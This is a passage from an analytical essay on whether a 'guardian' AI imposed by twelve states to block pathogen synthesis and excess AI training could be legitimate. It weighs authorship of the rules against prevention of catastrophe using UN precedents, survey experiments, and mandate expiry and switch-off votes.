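The twelve states' estimate of three years for joint drafting therefore looks optimistic. By their figures, waiting five and a half years would add about 9.4 percentage points of risk, compared with 5.3 for three years. The jointly drafted rules might also be weaker. The Pandemic Agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, and it is hard to imagine the same governments agreeing to an AI that could stop their laboratories.

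However, the table makes the emergency bodies look faster than they were. The Security Council could write Resolution 1373 in 17 days largely because it drew on the 1999 treaty, which others had spent years negotiating. The health regulations took ten years, but member states adopted them only two years after SARS because so much of the drafting was already done. A crisis seems to speed up agreement on a text that already exists. Speed also depends on the subject. The annex has stalled over who gets the vaccines, and a cap on AI training could easily stall too, while a short list of forbidden pathogens might pass much faster.

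### The attempts to govern AI in late 2026

Governments and companies tried several times to agree on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, but none of these attempts produced a binding rule. In the week of 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. According to Aguirre's statement for the Future of Life Institute, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the heads of three AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common testing standards that same week, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

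On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary, and *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that six companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that the call has no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

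At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, asking member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and that its scientific panel gives them all the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel could be especially useful, since a body of this kind might one day check a figure like the twelve states' 2%.

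A year would be very fast for a treaty among all states, though perhaps enough for a short set of principles. The summit in Barbados also showed how the agenda changes when more countries help set it. Participants asked for regional pools of computing power as well as safety rules, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms. Twelve rich states drafting alone would probably have left out access to AI.

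In principle, the Security Council could impose AI rules on every state, as it did with nonproliferation rules in Resolution 1540. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that international bodies take such powers only when the strongest states want them to or at least accept it. The United States has a veto and its president has rejected any international scheme, so the Council is unlikely to act soon. The same condition has protected powerful countries from emergency rules they dislike. A guardian strong enough to enforce its list against a great power would remove that protection, which might give great powers a reason to attack it before its makers could switch it on.

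### Rules that states could ignore

All these rules depended on people who could have refused to carry them out. China withheld outbreak data from WHO, and many governments missed their deadlines under Resolution 1540. States eventually stopped objecting, but this is weak evidence that they would accept a guardian, because they could neglect these rules with little consequence, whereas a guardian would enforce every rule from the first day.

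Because officials could refuse to enforce the Security Council's decisions, unjust ones could also be corrected. The Council couldn't freeze Kadi's accounts itself, so it needed European officials to do it, and a European court could order them to stop. If a guardian AI blocked a biologist's DNA order directly, a judge who found the decision unjust would have nobody to instruct. Objectors would have to persuade the guardian's makers, who resemble the Council's permanent members in this comparison.

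Formal amendment is a poor substitute unless it is designed carefully. Heupel and colleagues consider three democratic responses to emergency rule in the EU. Citizens could regulate emergency powers in advance, bring new institutions under democratic control afterwards, or dismantle the ones they reject. Courts tend to defer to governments in a crisis, which weakens advance regulation. The other two responses usually require a treaty change, which any single government can block. A guardian would have the same defect if amending its rules required the consent of every major power.

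The twelve states could build the missing step into the guardian. For example, they could require it to release any blocked order within a month unless a court in the buyer's country confirmed the block. Someone in Kadi's position would then have a judge who could end the block, and might wait weeks instead of eleven years. But a corrupt or frightened court could also let through an order for a dangerous pathogen, so the twelve would have to decide how much of the guardian's reliability they were willing to give up.

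## What survey experiments show about the rules people accept

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, argue that popular legitimacy helps an international organisation obtain resources, take decisions and secure compliance. Unlike the Security Council, a guardian AI could enforce its rules without willing compliance, but sociological legitimacy would still matter because the guardian would need resources and political support.

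The guardian would run on chips and electricity that people supply, and it might learn of DNA orders only from companies' reports. Engineers could sabotage its data centres, companies could stop reporting, and voters in the twelve states could elect governments that promised to switch it off. If resistance raised the yearly risk under the guardian from 0.2% to 0.8%, a third of its benefit would disappear. A minority could mount this resistance, since even 1% of the excluded population is about 50 million people.

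How much public opinion matters also depends on the guardian's design. A guardian that stops unless other states renew its mandate needs their approval at every renewal. The one in the night-watchman post would prevent anyone from shutting it down outside the agreed procedures, so public opinion would have most of its influence before the makers switched it on.

### Results, participation and power

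In *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2019) asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to choose between imaginary commissions that would build a public transport line. In this conjoint experiment, the commissions' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

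Respondents cared most about results. *Why it's not just about the outcome*, the researchers' summary, reports that people were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. They also preferred elected members to independent experts or local government delegates, and open proceedings to closed ones, but by smaller margins. The size of these effects depends on which options the researchers compared, so a smaller difference in overspending would probably have mattered less. Nobody knows how much catastrophic risk people would weigh the same as a tenth of a transport budget.

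Strebel and colleagues found that respondents cared about who sat on the commission whether or not it overspent. They found no evidence for some political scientists' claim that people want a say only when government performs badly. Respondents cared more about who sat on the commission when it could act without local governments' approval. If people judge a guardian in the same way, they would care more about who wrote its rules because it can act without anyone's approval, and a good safety record would not remove that concern.

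Dellmuth and colleagues studied institutions closer in scale to a guardian. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on armed conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. Some respondents first read one favourable sentence about the organisation, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each sentence raised average confidence.

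| What respondents read | Average across all three cases | UN work on armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| It meets in public | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 | 0.32 (not significant) |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| It strengthens democracy in affected countries | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| It is effective | 0.37 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| It benefits everyone equally | 0.38 | 0.29 (not significant) |

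Across the three cases, people responded to both procedure and results. The figures for armed conflict are less certain. An equal say for all countries is the item closest to authorship, and effectiveness is the closest to prevention, but chance could explain either effect. People may still have cared about these things, since with about 1,300 people in each comparison, the true effect of an equal say could be anything from a slight fall in confidence to a rise of half a point.

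People also seem wary of power itself. In May 2019 Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) asked Germans and Americans to compare imaginary international organisations. Respondents had less confidence in organisations with extensive authority over their member states. They had more confidence in organisations that kept the peace than in ones that promoted free trade. A guardian would have the kind of purpose respondents preferred, but also the extensive authority that reduced their confidence.

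### Shortcuts during COVID-19

The twelve states would be acting in an emergency, when people may be more willing to excuse shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, said his government's decrees would no longer be in force by the time they reached the Constitutional Court. Werner and Heinisch (2024), in *Democracy Amid Pandemic*, asked 1,200 Austrians in September 2020 about measures that appeared effective but were partly unconstitutional. The effect of feeling that the pandemic had harmed their health or finances on people's willingness to accept such measures depended on their attitudes to government and democracy. The feeling alone did not make them more willing.

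In *When do citizens tolerate democratic violations?*, Papp and Nkansah describe a conjoint experiment in which 1,000 Hungarians judged how democratic different emergency regimes were. Respondents rated regimes as more democratic when deaths were falling or the economy was growing, even if the government had broken important democratic rules. They were willing to let experts temporarily replace elected politicians. Good results also made them more tolerant of postponed elections, but not of restrictions on speech or assembly.

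Respondents wanted parliament to help make emergency laws, or at least to approve government decrees afterwards, which gives some support to acting first and seeking authorisation later. But they demanded a fixed end to emergency powers only when health and economic conditions were good. People outside the twelve states might likewise ask for an end date only once the danger seemed to have passed, when the guardian was already running, so its makers would need to set the date before the public demanded one.

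Americans seemed less concerned about procedure. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, asked more than 8,000 adults to judge pandemic policies and varied whether the president had acted alone or gone through Congress. The difference in procedure had almost no effect on support, even in places where the pandemic was severe. Party and ideology predicted people's views much better. A majority either supported or were indifferent to suspending Congress or delaying the 2020 presidential election.

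However, American voters elect both the president and Congress, so the experiment compared two institutions in which respondents already had a say. It cannot show how they would react to rules from twelve foreign governments.

### Decisions made by AI

An early experiment suggests that people think less of a decision when an AI makes it alone. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 members of a German survey panel to each evaluate one of three ways of setting the European Union's annual budget (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, 2020). Politicians decided in the first, an AI decided in the second, and in the third the AI proposed a budget and politicians passed it. The budget was identical in all three.

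Respondents rated the AI acting alone below the politicians on every measure. The gap was about half a point on a five-point scale for whether citizens could take part and influence the decision. It was smaller for whether the budget would achieve its goals, where the AI scored 3.15 and the politicians 3.37. The combined arrangement scored 3.29 on goals, and its lead over the AI there could be due to chance. It scored clearly higher than the AI on participation, the quality of the process and acceptance of the decision.

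Starke and Lünich had expected people to anticipate better results from an AI than from politicians. Instead, respondents expected worse results from the same budget when an AI had chosen it. That doubt may have faded as AI has improved, but greater competence would not address the complaint that citizens had no influence. The panel did not represent the German population. Setting a budget is also a more political task than enforcing a list of rules that people have written, so respondents might have accepted an AI more readily as an enforcer.

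Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested tasks closer to enforcement. They gave about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, with either people or AI doing the work. Descriptions that emphasised the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made respondents feel that citizens had less control.

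Other versions emphasised that people could not understand the AI's decisions, could not challenge them, or could not easily stop relying on it. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply in these versions. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early benefits encourage governments to rely on AI until the loss of control becomes obvious. The same could happen with a guardian if countries closed their own inspectorates because it was working well.

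The early result has therefore held only in part. People can welcome AI that makes a public service more efficient but still object when they cannot check or reverse what it does. General reassurance may not help much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing trust in government and concerns about privacy predicted these attitudes better. Publishing a list of principles would probably win over few people who already distrusted the twelve states.

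### Global rules for AI

The largest recent experiment concerns rules for AI, not rules enforced by an AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level.

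Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety. They also preferred government control and international rules, but each had only about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. In China, this preference was too small to rule out chance.

International rules were popular in five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The night-watchman post describes a treaty between these two countries as one way a guardian could be created. In that case, the publics with the most influence over its makers may be among the least interested in sharing control.

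These results suggest that many people would sympathise with a guardian's purpose, but they do not show that people care four times as much about preventing disaster as about writing the rules. The experiment presented "safety" as a general aim without numbers, and it did not specify which countries would have a vote under the "international" option. A rule written by the twelve states would be international even though it excluded most of the world.

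### From imagined institutions to a real guardian

In these experiments, researchers told respondents how well an institution had performed. Nobody could tell the public with the same certainty that a guardian had cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.2%, so a guardian may gain less support from its results than the experiments suggest.

Most respondents also had nothing at stake in their answers. A respondent who approves of limits on AI training might feel differently if the limits shut down her employer. One who demands a vote on every rule might stop insisting after a laboratory leak kills thousands of people nearby. The COVID-19 surveys took place in a real emergency, but they still asked people to judge written scenarios, and none described a machine that people could not disobey.

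People can also see a decision as more legitimate without gaining any power over it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some used an interactive display of other people's experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected. They considered the process more legitimate than those who didn't use the display, and they trusted and understood other participants more.

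A tool like this could help people accept losing a fair vote. But the twelve states could also use it to collect stories from the excluded 60% and raise approval of the guardian while still making every decision themselves. The higher approval would not give them a right to rule.

### An experiment on the worked case

Researchers could test the guardian directly with a conjoint experiment in countries inside and outside the group that would build it. They would vary these features independently:

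| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who decides the rules | The twelve states alone; the twelve after consulting others; all states in a binding vote |
| Yearly risk with the guardian, compared with 2% without it | 1%; 0.5%; 0.2% |
| Who estimated the risk | The twelve states; auditors whom the excluded states appointed |
| Who can switch the guardian off | Nobody; the twelve states; a majority of all states |

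Small yearly percentages are hard to compare, so respondents should also see the chance of a catastrophe over thirty years. It would be about 45% without the guardian and 6% with the most effective version.

The results could show how much safety people would give up for authorship of the rules. Suppose that cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2% raises support by eight percentage points, and a binding vote raises it by six. If support rises at a constant rate as risk falls, respondents value the vote about as much as a cut of 0.6 percentage points in yearly risk. Over nine years, an extra 0.6 points of risk per year would roughly equal the 5.3 points of risk that three years of joint drafting would add. Those respondents might therefore accept the delay if they expected the guardian to last longer than nine years.

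The researchers should also check whether people care less about who wrote the rules when the guardian prevents more harm. Measuring how one feature changes the effect of another takes about four times as many respondents as measuring a single effect with the same precision, so 2,000 respondents per country might be too few to answer this question for each country separately.

Researchers should ask respondents what they would do as well as which guardian they prefer. Respondents could say whether they would report a neighbour's hidden laboratory, vote for a party that promised to switch the guardian off, or help someone evade it. These answers would still only be people's predictions of their own behaviour, so a small trial with a real institution would be more informative. A DNA supplier could let a random half of its customers vote on some of its screening rules, then compare how often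 customers in each group complained or ordered elsewhere.

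## What follows when authorship and prevention point in opposite directions

The four positions differ on whether the twelve states owe people a binding vote. A survey could not settle that question, though it could measure how much extra risk people would accept in return for a vote. Three versions of the worked case show how the positions differ.

In one version, called the unchosen guardian, the twelve switch their system on alone. Ten years later, auditors appointed by the excluded states find good evidence that it has cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2%, but most of the world still has no say in its rules. In another, called the missed disaster, all states and a worldwide vote adopt the rules, and then a pathogen that nobody put on the list kills 50 million people. In a third, called the switch-off vote, the guardian runs for ten years without a catastrophe. Majorities of both people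 and states then order its makers to turn it off, in a vote that everyone accepts as fair.

The table gives each position's verdict. The combined view is the one that requires both a fair origin and good results.

| Position | Unchosen guardian | Missed disaster | Switch-off vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | It may stop attacks but has no right to rule | The rules are legitimate, and their authors should amend them | It must stop |
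| Prevention | It is legitimate | The rules keep their claim only if no better ones were available | It may continue if the danger is well established |
| Combined | It is presumed illegitimate until most democracies consent | The rules are legitimate if their authors correct them | It loses its claim and should stop |
| Acting first | It was permissible at the start, but ten years is too long | The rules are legitimate, and officials may add the pathogen now and seek approval later | It must stop |

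Under all four positions, the unchosen guardian may stop a man who is about to release a plague. Defenders of prevention think so because the guardian has authority over him, and defenders of authorship because he has no right to release the plague. The two sides disagree about the engineer whose training run slightly exceeds the cap and endangers nobody. Defenders of prevention think she has a duty to comply if the cap does more good when everyone keeps to it, while defenders of authorship think she has no such duty.

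After the missed disaster, hardly anyone would want to abolish the guardian. Defenders of authorship would ask the states that wrote the list to correct it, while defenders of prevention would compare it with the alternatives. If no expert had suspected the organism, the twelve states would have missed it too. But if experts had warned about it and a bloc of states kept it off the list to protect an industry, the rules have a much weaker claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane point out that calling an institution legitimate but flawed encourages critics to reform it rather than reject it, which seems right for a guardian that missed one pathogen and still blocks many others.

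The positions do differ on who may add the organism to the list. Defenders of prevention and defenders of acting first would both let the twelve add it that afternoon, but only defenders of acting first would insist on a vote afterwards. Defenders of authorship would leave the decision to the body that voters authorised to keep the list, which could act just as fast if the voters had planned for it.

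### The vote to switch it off

If the guardian works, a decade without a catastrophe is only about 1.2 times as likely as it would be if the yearly risk were still 2%, so voters can reasonably doubt the guardian. But if the twelve are right about the danger, switching the guardian off adds 1.8 percentage points of risk each year, or 18 million expected deaths a year if a catastrophe would kill a billion people.

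Mittiga raises this problem for national governments when he asks what should happen if a majority votes not to deal with an emerging threat to its existence. He points to the thousands of people who organised and voted against mask rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because he ranks safety above democracy in an emergency, his theory suggests that the guardian's makers could refuse to obey a vote to switch it off. His requirement that emergency measures be necessary makes refusal harder to justify, since people can vote against the guardian without voting to let plagues spread. If inspectors and DNA screening could prevent most of what the guardian prevents, switching it off would add far less than 1.8 points of risk a year.

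If the makers may ignore a vote whenever they are sure the voters are wrong, that vote and every later one are only advisory. The makers' certainty is also poor evidence that the voters are wrong, because makers who had come to enjoy their power would probably report the same certainty. Refusing to follow the vote would confirm that people cannot stop the guardian, which may be what the voters feared.

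The outvoted minority might complain that it must live with a danger it voted against. Buchanan and Keohane accept that self-government has limits, since a majority that persecutes a minority cannot excuse itself by pointing to its votes. But persecution burdens other people, whereas this majority takes on the same risk as everyone else.

The complaint has more force when someone makes it for children and later generations, who had no vote. Mittiga thinks a "stewardship standard" is emerging, under which a government that neglects future people is less legitimate, and cites Wales's Future Generations Commissioner as an example. A similar official could be allowed to demand a second vote a year later, but not to cancel the result. That would give voters who had acted in a panic time to reconsider.

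The ballot could also let voters decide on each of the guardian's tasks separately. As a variant of its main proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests several AI systems with separate goals, such as one that protects against biological threats and another that prevents the deployment of unsafe AI. Voters who resented the training cap could then switch off the system that enforces it and keep the one that blocks pathogens, which they couldn't do if a single system did both.

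### Four ways to rank the two grounds

A rule that always puts authorship first is hardest to defend when an attack is known to be coming. Suppose inspectors from every region agree that a group has finished a weapon and will release it within a month, but the order to switch off the system took effect yesterday. Obeying the order could lead to millions of deaths. Defenders of the rule can answer that stopping an identified attacker doesn't require authorship, so the makers may use the system once more against that group and then answer to the voters. This works only if the exception stays small. Makers who treated every suspicious DNA order as an attack would in effect still be running the guardian, so people outside the twelve would have to confirm each use.

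Tyranny is a problem for a rule that always puts prevention first. Mittiga cites the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which a commander of Gilead, a theocracy that enslaves women, boasts to foreign ambassadors that it has cut carbon emissions by 78% in three years. Mittiga argues that no environmental policy could make such a regime legitimate. Yet he allows that an effective climate policy might count for more if, some decades from now, only the complete abandonment of liberal democracy could prevent collapse. Defenders of prevention can more safely rely on Scharpf's definition of output legitimacy, which already includes protection against abuse by those in power.

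That answer does not cover a milder case. Suppose the twelve states' guardian leaves a yearly risk of 0.20%, and one that the whole world wrote would leave 0.21%. Under a strict ranking, the twelve states' guardian wins permanently. The difference of 100,000 expected deaths a year matters, but people accept more than a million road deaths a year for the convenience of driving. Nobody could measure so small a difference in the risk of catastrophe, either. The best reply is to treat differences too small to measure as ties and decide them by authorship.

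A rule that sets minimum standards for both authorship and prevention can leave people with no guardian. Suppose it requires the consent of most democracies and a yearly risk below 0.5%. The twelve states' guardian is safe enough but lacks that consent, while a jointly written one has the consent but leaves a risk of 1%. Neither qualifies, so the risk stays at 2%, even though the jointly written guardian would halve it and nobody objects to its origin. Buchanan and Keohane's conditions on conduct and benefit avoid such results because they are only presumptions. By that reasoning, the world could run the jointly written guardian while engineers made it safer.

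The remaining rule puts prevention first for a limited period and authorship first after that. Its weakness is that the period may never end, and the UN Charter is a discouraging precedent. In 1945 smaller states accepted the five great powers' veto along with a promise that members could review the arrangement later. *Reviving Article 109*, published by WFM-IGP, a group that campaigns for world federation, explains that these states tried to secure the promise by having a proposal for a review conference go automatically on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session if no conference had met by then. The proposal went on the agenda in 1955, and the Assembly decided in principle to hold the conference but put off the date.

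Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, an opinion piece in favour of reform, complains that the Charter review conference has still not met after 81 years. Any changes it proposed would need ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five with a veto. Security Council Report (2026), published by an independent research group, therefore expects the veto to stay for the foreseeable future.

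Supporters of a time limit can reply that the Charter set a date for discussing the great powers' privilege but none for ending it, so the privilege continued when the discussion stalled. If the guardian's authority ended on a fixed date unless other states renewed it, delay would work against the founders.

### What an unauthored guardian would owe

People who accept an unauthored guardian for a time can still demand much from its makers. In *Power Procedures and Periphery*, Peters discusses the legal scholar Devika Hovell's argument that the Security Council is a kind of trustee for the international community and therefore has duties to inform, consult, give reasons and account for its actions. On this view, a permanent member that uses its veto out of self-interest violates a duty not to exploit its position. The twelve states would hold more power than the Council does, over people who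 never appointed them, so their duties should be at least as strict.

The twelve would owe everyone the narrowest rules that work. If inspectors could control some pathogen as well as the guardian does, the twelve should take it off the list. The monitoring should be narrow too. Forethought suggests that its code could set different levels of checking for different harms, because a few people evading a galactic tax would do little damage, while a single collapse of the physical vacuum could destroy everything. Similarly, a guardian on Earth could check every DNA order for smallpox genes but never read the customers' email.

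Excluded states are also owed evidence, and publishing it is only part of the duty. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards that officials must meet, information about whether they have met them, and the ability to penalise them if they have not. Excluded states that could only read the guardian's log would have the information but no ability to penalise. They might also need the power to freeze any new rule while the log was late or incomplete. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from national agencies' practice of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments before adopting it. Outsiders should also be able to challenge the standards, because otherwise the twelve could set themselves standards that are easy to meet.

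If the guardian blocks a biologist's order, the biologist would need to be able to appeal to someone independent of the twelve. As with the Security Council's Ombudsperson, that person's decision should take effect unless the states in charge jointly block it.

The makers should announce the date for ratification before they switch the guardian on. Negotiations over a better text may overrun, as those on the Pandemic Agreement did. That is no reason to postpone ratification, because people could vote yes or no on the existing rules within months.

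Finally, the founders should have votes on amendments but no veto. Adding a prohibition should be harder than removing one, because every addition extends the reach of a machine that people cannot disobey. Suppose a new prohibition needs two-thirds of the world's people and a removal needs half. The twelve, with 40% of the population, could then block an addition by themselves but not a removal. Removing a rule can be a deadly mistake, but governments could still enforce the same ban by ordinary means.

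The night-watchman proposal would meet only some of these duties. It sets no date for ratification by anyone outside the major powers. Only those powers' consensus could amend or retire the guardian, so the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, could keep it running against the wishes of everyone else. Great powers may insist on a veto before joining, as they did in 1945, but the founders could agree at the start that their veto will lapse after ten years.

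A comment under the post points out that negotiations over ending the arrangement would depend on what happens if they fail. Today the last resort between states is war. If the guardian bans war, something else has to take its place, and unless the treaty says otherwise, that will be the guardian's continued rule. States that liked the arrangement could then keep it by letting the talks fail.

### Expiry or continuation

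A recent dispute over Iran shows how much can depend on the default outcome when nobody agrees. In 2015 the Security Council arranged to lift its sanctions on Iran under a deal that limited the country's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231 allowed any state in the deal to complain of serious non-compliance, after which the sanctions would return in thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, four members voted on 19 September to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained.

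The sanctions therefore came back. But China and Russia were among the four, and either could have vetoed a new resolution to impose sanctions. If the Council had needed one, the sanctions would not have returned, even with all fifteen members holding the same opinions.

If the guardian's mandate expires unless voters renew it, the main danger is a lapse. A six-month lapse that raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2% to 2% would add about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of one, or nine million expected deaths. Attackers might wait for the lapse, and if they doubled the 2% risk, the lapse would add about 1.9 points.

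States could also demand concessions in return for their votes. Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, warned in *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* that the United States and its allies could struggle to find the nine votes needed to keep contentious sanctions in place unless they compromised on the texts. Such bargaining may be the only way for the excluded 60% to get the guardian's rules changed.

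If the mandate continues unless voters revoke it, there is no lapse, but the people who benefit from the guardian can hold on to it. If revoking it took the votes of two-thirds of the world's people, the twelve states, with 40%, could keep it even if all five billion excluded people voted against it. Companies in the twelve states whose lead the training cap protects would have good reason to campaign to keep it. Safety could suffer too. A guardian that increased the yearly risk by only 0.1 points, compared with having none, would do as much harm in nine years as a six-month lapse, and nobody could stop it.

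An expiry date is not enough if the people who hold the power can keep extending it. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, where open-ended renewals can let an emergency go on indefinitely. The excluded states should therefore decide whether to renew the power.

Defenders of authorship prefer that the mandate expire, because they don't count silence as consent. Defenders of acting first must prefer this too, since they justified the guardian by saying its unapproved rule would be temporary. On the prevention view, the mandate should continue until evidence shows that it no longer helps. Supporters of the combined view lean towards expiry because they require ongoing consent, but they could accept a short grace period to keep basic protection in place.

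Voting on renewal a year before the mandate ended would reduce the conflict by giving states time to settle a quarrel before anyone lost protection. After expiry, the guardian could also switch to a weaker mode in which it only warned national police about suspicious orders. If that kept half the benefit, a six-month lapse would add 0.45 points of risk instead of 0.9.

Another option is to let a mandate continue but give outsiders a way to end it. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2015) calls this a trigger termination, a clause that lets someone other than the Council terminate all or part of a resolution. Its drafters must decide who can activate it, on what grounds and how soon it takes effect. Galbraith thinks the Council should use such clauses more often, partly because hesitant members are more likely to accept a measure if they know it can be ended. But she would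 usually require more than one state to activate them.

The Iran dispute supports that caution. Russia said there were no legal grounds for the complaint, while the United Kingdom replied that a state only had to believe that Iran had broken the deal. A third of the excluded states might be able to end a guardian's mandate on sixty days' notice if the guardian's makers had withheld evidence or the guardian had failed a test that both sides agreed on beforehand.

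### Who has to prove what

Suppose the yearly risk without the guardian is either 2% or 0.2%. The guardian would cut a 2% risk to 0.2% but would not reduce a 0.2% risk. Let q be the probability that the risk is 2%, and let a be the yearly risk, in percentage points, that the guardian itself adds. Switching it on reduces the expected yearly risk by 1.8q − a percentage points, so it makes people safer only if q is greater than a/1.8.

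The calculation leaves out any value people place on having a say. In the invented survey result above, respondents valued a binding vote as much as a 0.6-point cut in yearly risk. To account for this, the last column of the table adds 0.6 points to the yearly risk under an unauthored guardian.

| Yearly risk the guardian adds | Probability of the 2% figure needed on safety alone | Probability needed if a vote is also worth 0.6 points |
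|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6% | 39% |
| 0.5 points | 28% | 61% |
| 1 point | 56% | 89% |

If the guardian is very safe, someone who cares only about results would accept it given even a small chance of the higher danger, while someone who also values a vote would need much better evidence. Many defenders of authorship would reject the last column altogether, because they think no reduction in risk can make up for losing the right to take part.

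The twelve should bear the burden of proof at the start, since they want to coerce others and they hold the evidence. Outsiders who cannot see how the twelve reached their 2% estimate are like Buchanan and Keohane's car buyer whose seller refuses an inspection. The estimate should therefore count for very little while its basis is secret, even if it is correct.

The burden of proof can shift as the danger becomes more certain. Once auditors with full access have confirmed a high risk and tested the guardian, its opponents should have to show that inspectors or some other system would protect people nearly as well. The burden should return to the twelve if the estimated danger falls or if they end the auditors' access.

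The positions differ on how far evidence shifts the burden of proof. On the prevention view, strong evidence can put the whole burden on people who want to switch the guardian off. Defenders of acting first might accept a credible forecast on the first day but would require audited results before a renewal. On the combined view, evidence can establish the benefit but cannot replace consent. Defenders of authorship would let evidence extend the permission to stop attacks, but they do not think voters have to prove anything before refusing to be ruled.

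### Which standard fits which conditions

Putting prevention first for a limited time is appropriate when outsiders have confirmed the danger and it could strike before other states can vote. It also requires a guardian that people can switch off and a mandate that expires automatically. In the worked case, this could justify blocking the synthesis of listed pathogens during the months that a yes-or-no vote would take. Three years of the training cap would be much harder to justify because its benefits are less certain and its burdens fall unequally.

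Authorship should come before prevention when waiting does little harm. Forethought would consider delaying the departure of space probes until people have reflected enough on the nightwatchman's code. This is reasonable because a probe endangers nobody before it leaves. Authorship should also come first when only the twelve have measured the danger. If they will not let outsiders check the 2% figure, they can still run the guardian at home, where their own citizens can authorise it.

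Once other states have had time to vote, a guardian needs a minimum of both authorship and prevention. The emergency no longer excuses a lack of authorship, and a guardian that everyone approved but that stopped no attacks would add its own dangers without any benefit. The rules of a guardian that meets both minimums could keep their authority after it failed to prevent a disaster, provided their authors corrected them, but not after a fair vote to end them.

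Prevention alone can justify stopping an attack in progress, but it is a poor basis for a standing power over everyone. The hardest case is a fair vote to switch the AI off when extinction is almost certain and no other defence exists, because it is difficult to insist that the makers obey. But to justify refusing, they would need evidence strong enough to convince auditors whom the voters trusted, and with that evidence they could probably have won the vote.
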